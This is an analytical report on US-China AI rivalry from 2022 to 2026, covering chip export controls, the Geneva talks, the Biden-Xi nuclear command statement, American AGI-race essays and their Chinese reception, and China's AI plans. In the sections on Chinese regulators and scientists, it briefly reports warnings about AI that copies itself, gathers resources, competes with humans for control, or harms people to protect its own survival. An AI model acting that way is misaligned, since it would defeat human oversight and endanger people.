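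Nvidia's response to the first controls helps explain the October 2023 change. The company made versions of its best chips for China that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, just slow enough to stay within the rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its AI model. When the bureau banned these versions, Nvidia designed the H20. American officials could honestly describe the ban as closing loopholes in an existing policy, while Chinese companies could point out that chips they had bought legally in September were illegal by November.

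Xi took up the phrase when he met Biden in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reports that he spent considerable time on technology in his opening remarks and said that "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should pursue. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), he also warned against using national security as a pretext to "constrain and contain other countries". He listed China's right to development among four red lines, along with Taiwan, and complained that trust would suffer if Washington said one thing and did another. That complaint covered Taiwan and many other issues as well as chips, but it suggests that American assurances about a small yard did little to reassure Beijing while the list of controls was getting longer.

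### Self-reliance and retaliation

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The Congressional Research Service dates the national policy to 2014, when the government set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. On 16 October 2022, nine days after the controls, Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China must win the battle for key technologies and become self-reliant in science. The party spends months drafting such speeches, and Xi had been calling for self-reliance for years, so the timing alone doesn't show that he was replying to Washington.

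The controls probably changed how Chinese companies behaved more than what China's leaders wanted. Whatever the government's plans recommended, an internet company had good reason to buy Nvidia's chips as long as it could count on getting them, and after 2022 it could not. In 2025 Chinese firms supplied more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped in China, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. By May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 model could run on several kinds of Chinese chip, including Huawei's.

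The pressure did not necessarily make China stronger. Cai expects higher costs at first, then a push to find substitutes, and a real jump in ability only after a long time, if at all. Cai warns that the gap could become permanent if companies merely duplicate each other's work or settle for poor substitutes. Cai is more cautious than the foreign ministry, which claims that controls only backfire.

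China also retaliated by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which manufacturers of chips, cars and weapons need. Its market regulator pursued American chip companies, and in September 2025 it announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust decision. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, lists halted production at electric-car makers among the harms from this retaliation.

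China's retaliation worked at least once. In 2025 the United States required licences for the software that engineers use to design chips. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. This is the clearest example of escalation in the episode, and it was over material restrictions that affected both sides. Officials could bargain over these restrictions, which they could not easily do with a speech about keeping a lead.

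### Did the controls buy time?

American officials had evidence for their military argument. In 2015 the bureau blacklisted four Chinese organisations over supercomputers it believed were being used in nuclear weapons work. In 2025 the American company Cadence pleaded guilty over sales of chip-design software to a Chinese military university on the same blacklist. These cases show that military buyers wanted American technology and sometimes got it through ordinary commercial channels.

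The Cairo Review objects that the controls hit the wrong companies, because those building China's best AI models are civilian and have little or no connection to the armed forces. This is a fair criticism of how the controls were justified, but it does not show that they were unwise. The armed forces can use models built by civilian companies, and the State Council's 2017 plan called for moving civilian AI into the armed forces quickly.

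The other American argument is that the controls bought time. The NSCAI thought that slowing competitors could preserve American defence advantages for long periods. But by 2026 American AI models were only months ahead. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance cites a Stanford report in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on the Arena benchmark in March 2026. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind".

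Supporters of the controls can reply that without them the gap would have been smaller still, or China would have led. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much computing power as it liked. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe how China would have done with full access to American chips. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on chipmaking equipment by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that blacklisting a Chinese company had some effect on that company, but that others got around the rules by disguising who the buyer was. McGuire (2025), a former White House official who had worked on the controls, asked Congress to strengthen them in the testimony *Protecting the Foundation*. The evidence so far fits a modest delay better than either a complete failure or the lasting lead that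 Sullivan wanted.

### The Geneva talks

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on the dangers of AI, a month after the United States had tightened the chip controls. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Chhabra, who had helped build the controls, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. It lists Chinese officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the party's foreign affairs office. Zhuang, Han and Sim report that Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese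 delegation. The statement names no defence officials from either country.

At the first US-China dialogue on AI, the Americans raised China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to the Associated Press' *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. Both governments called the talks constructive. But China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) notes that they ended without decisions or a joint statement, and a second round never took place under Biden.

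China had reasons to attend the meeting even if it did not trust Washington. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing hoped to learn about American thinking, influence it, and look like a responsible power. The chip controls may have been another reason to attend, since Chinese officials could talk directly to the people responsible for them.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

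Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement before, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Both governments' accounts report the affirmation in almost the same words. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that the two leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account in English does not include this, perhaps because China was less willing to publicise a principle that could apply to the drones and command systems it was building.

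The NSCAI, the same commission that wanted to slow China's chip industry, had already proposed in 2021 that the United States make this promise and press Russia and China to make it too. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* admitted that nobody could verify the promise but argued that it could still help. It called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but its reasoning describes what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise alone changes nothing. The commission thought a country would build a dangerous automatic launch system mainly out of fear that its rival was building one. If so, neither side gains much by lying, and even a promise that nobody can verify can reassure both.

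The commissioners saw a limit to this argument. Some leaders might hand the decision to a machine because they trusted it more than their own officers to carry out an order, and a political promise would do little to prevent that.

The two governments could agree on the statement while the chip controls were in place mainly because it required neither side to do anything the controls had made contentious. The United States already had this policy. China did not have to reveal a weapon, open a laboratory or accept an inspection, and the United States did not have to sell any chips. An accidental nuclear war would also be equally bad for both countries, whichever was ahead in AI. Xiao writes that when Chinese and American officials consider a proposal, they first ask whether it would help the other side. This one was acceptable because it helped neither side more.

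The nuclear statement also depended on contact between the two countries. China had suspended high-level military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It agreed to resume them at the same California meeting that produced the AI talks. The Washington Times (2024) reports that several official meetings came before the nuclear statement. Unofficial contacts may also have helped. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University with exploring new issues before governments had fully formed their positions.

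The Cairo Review argues that American chip policy has blocked progress towards international rules on AI safety. The record of 2022 to 2024 supports a weaker claim. China had resisted a regular dialogue with the United States on strategic weapons for nearly a decade before the NSCAI reported, so the controls cannot explain all of its reluctance. The military talks were interrupted over Taiwan, not chips. But the cooperation that survived was narrow, and Xiao suggests why the controls would keep it that way. American negotiators tend to think that rules and inspections gradually build trust, while Chinese officials more often want trust before they accept rules. On that view, a government that restricts China's access to technology has not yet earned the trust that deeper cooperation requires.

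### Licensed sales

By 2026 Washington was willing to sell China some advanced chips, but Beijing was reluctant to buy them. The January 2026 rules let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if it gave the American government a share of the revenue and sent the chips through the United States for testing. Around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by 25 May.

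Trump said that China had not bought the chips "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance also blames the American conditions, arguing that paying Washington a share would mean accepting its authority over the supply chain. Chinese officials worried that someone could tamper with the chips during testing, and had raised similar security concerns about the H20 after its approval in 2025. Some of this may be bargaining, since China could use such concerns to press for better chips, as the Congressional Research Service suspected in the case of the H20.

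Many in Washington wanted tighter controls. A House committee advanced a bill to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with America's, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology that it could copy and use to overtake the United States. The controls on the most advanced chips were still in force in September 2026, when Amodei called for keeping them. A Chinese company deciding in 2026 whether to order H200s therefore had to consider whether the current administration or a later one would cut off the supply again.

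## American essays on a race to AGI, as read in China

Between June 2024 and January 2026, American executives, researchers and a congressional commission published seven prominent texts about a race with China to build AGI. These texts come closer than the chip controls to showing what talk does by itself, because publishing an essay costs little and the controls cost American companies sales, although the controls were in force the whole time. Chinese technology writers summarised several of the texts as warnings about AI and often left out the parts about China. Critics worry that Chinese leaders might start racing to AGI because Americans keep telling each other that China already is.

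### What the essays said about China

In a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and wanted "democratic AI" to prevail over an authoritarian kind (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would make foreign companies hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build cyberweapons (excerpted in OODA Loop, 2024). The Decoder reports that his evidence about China was its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which the State Council announced in 2017. He told Axios (2024) that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

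The Chinese foreign ministry tends to answer this kind of argument in general terms. When a reporter asked in June 2026 about Western claims that the AI race had become a contest between China and the United States, Mao Ning called for dialogue instead of confrontation (Zhao 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). Her answer would fit almost any American text about a race, so it is little evidence of how officials read a particular one.

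Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) took a more alarmed tone than Altman's op-ed. In the passages that Transformer quotes, he predicted that China's leaders would come to see how much AGI mattered, and he thought the free world's survival depended on the outcome of the race. He wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, and a Manhattan Project for AI. He was mostly forecasting what China would do once its leaders took AGI seriously, rather than describing what they were already doing.

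The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. Sixteen months later, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) described leading American labs as betting on huge amounts of computing power, while China had organised around open development and rapid deployment. That account fits poorly with the idea of a race towards a single goal.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. He argued that the release made chip controls "even more existentially important". He expected two rival AI powers if China could get millions of advanced chips by 2026 or 2027, and thought the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead if it could not.

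In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states might deter each other from building superintelligence, much as nuclear powers deter each other from attacking. Wang had taken a different tone that January in a full-page newspaper advertisement, in which he told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". "AI 2027", published the same year by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario of a US–China race to superintelligence.

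Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) is mainly about the dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them. But he also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

### A Chinese engineer answers Amodei

Amodei's DeepSeek essay may have attracted more attention in China than in the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The policy specialist who wrote the article belongs to WeChat groups for leading Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors. Many of them thought Amodei was partly right but had left out important facts. One engineer complained that Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Wang and Amodei were all calling for restrictions on Chinese AI, so the subject was now politics and picking sides. Another member told Amodei that blowing out someone else's candle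 would not make his own shine brighter, a version of a saying Xi Jinping used in a 2023 speech.

One engineer wrote a full rebuttal, which many people shared. He thought any team with enough money and good engineers could have built a model like DeepSeek's in 2024 or 2025 from known techniques, and DeepSeek merely got there first. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but he argued that DeepSeek could have reached the same level without OpenAI's data by using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He also argued that chip controls could delay Chinese teams but not shut them out, because research papers, code and good engineering practice spread around the world. He saw AI as more like energy or cloud computing than like nuclear weapons, which one country can stop another from developing.

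Amodei would accept much of this. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model followed a familiar trend, in which the cost of a given quality of AI falls about fourfold a year. He also thought Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he considered that too late to matter because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. Much of the engineer's rebuttal concerns the long run, so it doesn't answer Amodei's argument about the next few years. It does expose the claim in Amodei's case that most needs support, that something will happen in those years to make a temporary lead decisive. By September 2026 China's best models trailed by about half a year, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

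In the same interview Amodei gave, for what he said was the first time, a safety reason for wanting America to lead. If the two countries were level, he argued, neither could risk slowing down, but if America were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He doubted that an agreement could achieve this, because no authority can bind Washington and Beijing the way a law can bind OpenAI and Google. He said treaties might make things "10% safer" and were worth having for that. He thought only compelling evidence of a danger to every country would achieve much more.

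The engineer's rebuttal is about dominance and exclusion, with no mention of safety. A Chinese reader who saw the essay but not the interview would have read Amodei's case for staying ahead without his case for using the lead to be careful.

### Sixty-one Chinese articles

The best evidence of how such essays are received in China is an AI Frontiers study in which a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI examined 61 Chinese sources. It covers four of the seven texts.

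| Essay | Chinese articles | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | More than 20 | Probably over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | More than 20 | Probably over 1 million |

Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The liveliest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on "The Adolescence of Technology" drew nearly 280,000 views. Some of this interest had little to do with AGI or China. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage about a year after it came out because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money.

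The 85 percent of sources classed as neutral in the study took no position on the essay's argument, but their tone could still be warm. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised "The Adolescence of Technology" the day after it came out and called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is among the best-known American supporters of chip controls on China.

Forty-three percent of sources mentioned US–China competition, usually in passing. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for "The Adolescence of Technology", and the totals imply roughly half for the other two essays combined. About two in five sources on "AI 2027" left out the competition, even though the plot is a race between the two countries.

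State media mostly did not cover the essays. The Paper, a state-owned news site, covered two of them, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". By September 2026 state media were more willing to report American fears. A Global Times report, translated by Cowhig and also carried by the state outlet Guangming Online, described three Anthropic researchers' warning that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. But days later the Global Times attacked Amodei's call for slower development.

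### One missing paragraph

Wall Street News, a large Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". The translation kept his general argument that governments could misuse powerful AI to seize or keep power, but dropped a paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A Chinese reader would learn that Amodei feared authoritarian governments with powerful AI, but not that he mainly had China's in mind, and would probably find his support for chip controls harder to understand.

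Other writers made smaller changes. A headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities" in its translation. AI Era shortened the timeline of "AI 2027" and removed everything about China.

According to AI Frontiers, individual writers and editors probably made these choices without orders. The originals are freely accessible in China, and some Chinese articles openly discuss the passages on China, which a general ban would have prevented. The motives it suggests are caution about a sensitive subject and readers' greater interest in technology than in geopolitics. The Wall Street News translation looks like caution, since cutting one paragraph from a nearly complete translation of a long essay saves readers little time. AI Era's timeline was short and had to leave something out, so readers' interests could play a larger part there, and also in the small number of articles on "Superintelligence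 Strategy".

The gap between 60 and 18 percent could reflect either fear or boredom, because the passages on China in "The Adolescence of Technology" are both more hostile to the party and less central to the argument. It would help to know whether the same outlets also drop passages on geopolitics from American essays that do not criticise the party. If they do, boredom is a better explanation than fear.

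Either way, this coverage is unlikely to provoke many Chinese readers into wanting a race, because the provocative parts seldom reach them. We can infer less from it about officials who follow American policy for a living, since they can read the originals.

### From WeChat to the regulators

AI Frontiers proposes that Chinese summaries of American essays may eventually influence policy. It bases this on Matt Sheehan's finding that people outside government pass foreign debates on to Chinese regulators. Writers at the WeChat accounts AI Era and Synced might therefore teach policymakers and senior engineers that AGI could arrive soon and be hard to control.

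Nobody has traced any of the four essays along this route. View counts do not show whether any readers draft regulations, and Sheehan's research concerns Chinese rule-making in general. In its September 2024 safety framework, the Cyberspace Administration first described AI that copies itself, gathers resources and competes with humans for control, according to NDTV's *Explained*. Only "Situational Awareness" had been published by then, so the other three essays could not have influenced that description. The September 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence, which might owe something to "AI 2027".

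But Chinese scientists had raised both dangers themselves. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. In 2020 the network security specialist Fang Binxing warned of AI systems that might harm people to protect their own survival. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. The collection shows that American essays did not introduce such views to China, but it cannot show how common they were, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. At most, the essays strengthened a concern that Chinese regulators could already have heard from their own scientists.

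Some of these scientists can also reach officials much more directly. In January 2026, the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation between Peng Fei, one of the newspaper's commentators, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Zeng has warned since at least 2023 that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants.

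### The Sanders panel

Zeng also took part in one of the few public attempts to discuss these dangers with American politicians. In April 2026, Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University spoke on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill about AI's risk to human survival. Sanders called for more international cooperation on regulating AI.

Transformer reports that conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly leads the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group that has run advertisements about the AI race. He claimed that Chinese propagandists wanted to convince Americans to stop building data centres, and that politicians such as Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

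Critics of Sanders had some reason for caution. Chinese scientists who advise their government cannot speak freely about it, and China would gain if America alone built fewer data centres. But Sanders was asking for rules that would bind both countries. Several sites in China carried a commentary that stressed his fears for human survival and his idea of a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

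The criticism made it riskier for an American politician to appear with Chinese scientists, but the Wall Street Journal reported around the same time that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent himself leading the American side.

### Testing the prophecy

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because repeating it could make it true. If Americans say that China is racing to AGI, their government might spend money and restrict exports in response. Chinese leaders could then conclude that AGI must be decisive, or at least that America means to use it against them, and start a crash programme that makes the original claim correct. Evidence for this would be a change in Chinese behaviour after 2024 that was aimed at AGI and had no better explanation than American talk.

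Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke found no such change in September 2025. Their Wire China article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, reports that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the real race was among American companies, which used the idea of Chinese AGI to justify it. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, recounts a similar view from an expert at a leading Chinese university, who said that large companies were pursuing AGI but that the idea did not drive party policy.

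### What the state planned and paid for

The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 set a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. By VandeHei's count, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan. It also has a chapter on computing power. On AGI, the plan says only that China would "explore development paths". Officials set a numerical target for AI adoption but none for AGI, which suggests that they wanted to keep the option of pursuing AGI open without committing to it.

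The chapter on computing power has less to do with a race than it seems to. An expert in DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan explains that local governments had built data centres to meet targets, often without enough electricity or customers, and that Beijing wanted to control where new ones went. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that China is also building a national network to pool computing power across public and private data centres. Pooling lets many users share spare capacity, whereas a crash programme to build AGI by the usual American method would put as many of the best chips as possible into one project. Transformer found no concerted move by the government to concentrate chips in this way, and RAND describes the existing allocation of AI chips among companies as inefficient.

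Chinese state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025, according to a New York Times report that enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ* summarises. But Chinese leaders gave priority to factories, hospitals and schools over AGI. They have reasons for this apart from American speeches, including a shrinking workforce and poor medical care in rural areas.

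### The case for a hidden AGI programme

Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that people who see only a policy of AI adoption miss the other half of the strategy, the pursuit of AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and systems modelled on the brain. Anhui province offered subsidies worth millions of dollars to winners of an AGI competition, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed the branches of AGI it wanted to develop. The same month Xi told the Politburo to gain the advantage in AI.

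This is good evidence that Chinese officials have funded AGI research for years. It is weaker evidence that China is in a national race to AGI. Johnson treats the AI+ plan's references to software agents and scientific models as AGI goals, but an agent that books train tickets or fills in tax forms need not be anything like AGI.

The absence of a giant computing cluster may be weak evidence that China isn't pursuing AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs BIGAI, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AI must learn by acting in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, agrees. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes an experiment along these lines. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a group from Peking University are putting AI into Wuhan's businesses and using a "social simulator" to extend it to daily life.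 They hope that an AI with the party's values built in will learn from these surroundings and develop into AGI. A programme like this would look much like ordinary AI adoption from outside, and a search for huge data centres could miss it.

However, nearly all this evidence is too old to support the prophecy. BIGAI opened four years before Altman's op-ed, and Beijing's AGI measures came out a year before "Situational Awareness". In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate about whether China is racing to AGI, the believer starts with chip funds from 2014, the 2017 plan and a remark by Xi in 2018. If these show that China was racing, it was racing before the American essays appeared.

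### Chinese companies in 2026

Chinese companies have been more open about AGI than the government. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in an industry that talks more about efficiency, adoption and robots. In September 2025 Wu called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But Chinese companies had far less to spend than American ones. Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates a January 2026 discussion in which Lin Junyang of Alibaba estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much computing power.

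Since then the companies have started to look more like they are racing. In June DeepSeek planned to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event that month that he wanted to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* also reports that local authorities co-hosted the event and senior Beijing officials took part.

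Several companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. American strategists expect this step to make a lead permanent. In July Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would concentrate on it for two years, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. In September Zhipu said it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a new $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system". The $5 billion was more than the company had raised in total up to the spring.

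CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a road map published that week by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. At first an AI only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Then it chooses how to improve itself, and later it works out what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The researchers gave no dates. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that in November Tang again called self-improvement a critical path to AGI.

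By late 2026, some leading Chinese companies were racing to AGI in the ordinary sense of the word, and officials were encouraging them. But the government had still not set a date for AGI or concentrated the country's chips on it.

### Talk or products?

Commercial motives are a more likely cause of this change than American essays. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, told a state-backed forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the next year. The company researchers had a commercial reason to be interested, since AI that does part of the research could save labour and computing power, and Chinese companies are short of chips.

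They had also seen that the work was possible. Yao Shunyu said in January that many talented people in China will take up a problem once someone has proved it can be solved, but that few will bet on an unproven idea. If he is right, a successful American model prompts more Chinese work on a problem than an essay predicting such a model.

The clearest case of the state urging companies on fits this explanation. When Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws in software, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, Mint reports. Zhipu said in August that it had matched Mythos. Officials were responding to a system that could break into Chinese computers, much as the People's Liberation Army had responded to AlphaGo's victories. Mythos is a far more direct threat than a Go program, and officials who had never read Aschenbrenner would still have had reason to want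 a Chinese version.

The essays may still have sped up the race, mainly by influencing what Americans did, though this effect is hard to detect. They helped persuade American investors and officials to fund the models that alarmed Beijing, and to support controls that made Chinese companies look for cheaper methods.

Chinese interest in the dangers of AI has grown along with the ambition. Tang promised billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival, though the journal did not call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

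## Vance's Paris speech and the 2025 plan "Winning the Race"

American essays about AGI reached most Chinese readers through bloggers and translators, and officials could ignore them more easily than a speech by the vice president. On 11 February 2025, JD Vance warned an international summit in Paris against working with "authoritarian regimes" on AI. The Chinese government responded within a day. In July the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", and three days later China's premier proposed a world organisation for AI. The proposal looked like a reply, but China had prepared most of what it announced before the American plan came out.

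### "An authoritarian master"

Vance came to Paris to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and he put innovation ahead of regulation and international agreements (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, capture foreign data and spread propaganda, and that his administration would block such efforts "full stop" (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He also told other governments that partnering with these regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". An AFP report in Space Daily called this a thinly veiled shot at China.

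Most talk of an AI race is aimed at Americans, but Vance was speaking to countries that might buy Chinese technology. He complained about cheap, subsidised exports as well as surveillance. The United States refused to sign the summit's joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed.

The next day an AFP reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the speech and the refusal. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), Guo said that China took AI safety seriously, favoured open-source AI and had helped developing countries build their abilities. He then objected to "drawing lines along ideological difference", overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology. His answer did not mention Vance or the United States.

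This was mild by the standards of that briefing. On other subjects, Guo accused the United States of severely violating trade rules and told it to "take a hard look at itself" over the origins of COVID-19. He may have been gentler about AI because listeners could compare China's engagement at the summit with Washington's refusal to sign for themselves. Earlier in the briefing, he had told the state broadcaster CCTV that Xi Jinping had sent a vice premier to Paris as his special representative and that China's signature showed its positive attitude. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, China had also launched its AI safety association on the sidelines of the summit.

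### Two plans in one week

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In the preface, President Trump wrote that the United States had to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House web page for the plan opens with the claim that America is in a race for global dominance in AI. It adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and security benefits.

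This is mostly the market version of the race. On the same day, the administration issued an order to promote exports of American AI technology. But the plan also has a section on countering Chinese influence in international organisations, and "unchallenged" is hard to read as ordinary commercial ambition. A Chinese official who already believed that the United States wanted to contain China would have found support for that view on the first pages.

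On 26 July Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). According to Geopolitechs, Li made three suggestions: spread the benefits of existing AI to everyone, work together on new breakthroughs, and govern AI jointly. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai.

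The conference published its own plan the same day. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, begins by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and calls for global solidarity to keep it safe and controllable.

The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* points out that the American and Chinese plans cover different things. The American plan deals with domestic industry, data centres, exports and security, while the Chinese one is confined to international governance, standards and norms. China set out its industrial ambitions a month later in a separate document, the AI+ Initiative. Comparing the two plans directly therefore makes China look more generous than America, because China's plan leaves out its ambitions for its own economy.

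### What China had already prepared

The conference was an annual event, and the Paris summit's statement had mentioned it in February. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) traces the Chinese plan to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. Officials could hardly have drafted and cleared a plan with 13 measures in three days. The new international organisation would also have needed months of preparation before the premier invited the world to join it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, later called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

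Li's line about an "exclusive game" is different, because a speechwriter could have added it overnight. But Li did not need to have read the American plan to say it. Vance had already set the tone in February. American companies had also publicly advised the White House on what the plan should contain, and Transformer reports that OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times. The complaint would have applied equally to the chip controls.

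If the White House had published its plan a week later, the Shanghai announcements would probably have been much the same, and journalists might have described it as a reply to China's. Race talk may have influenced how Li presented the proposals, but it did not cause China to make them.

### The new organisation

The organisation existed only as a proposal for a year. Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025, and officials were still stepping up preparations in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No country had publicly said it would join.

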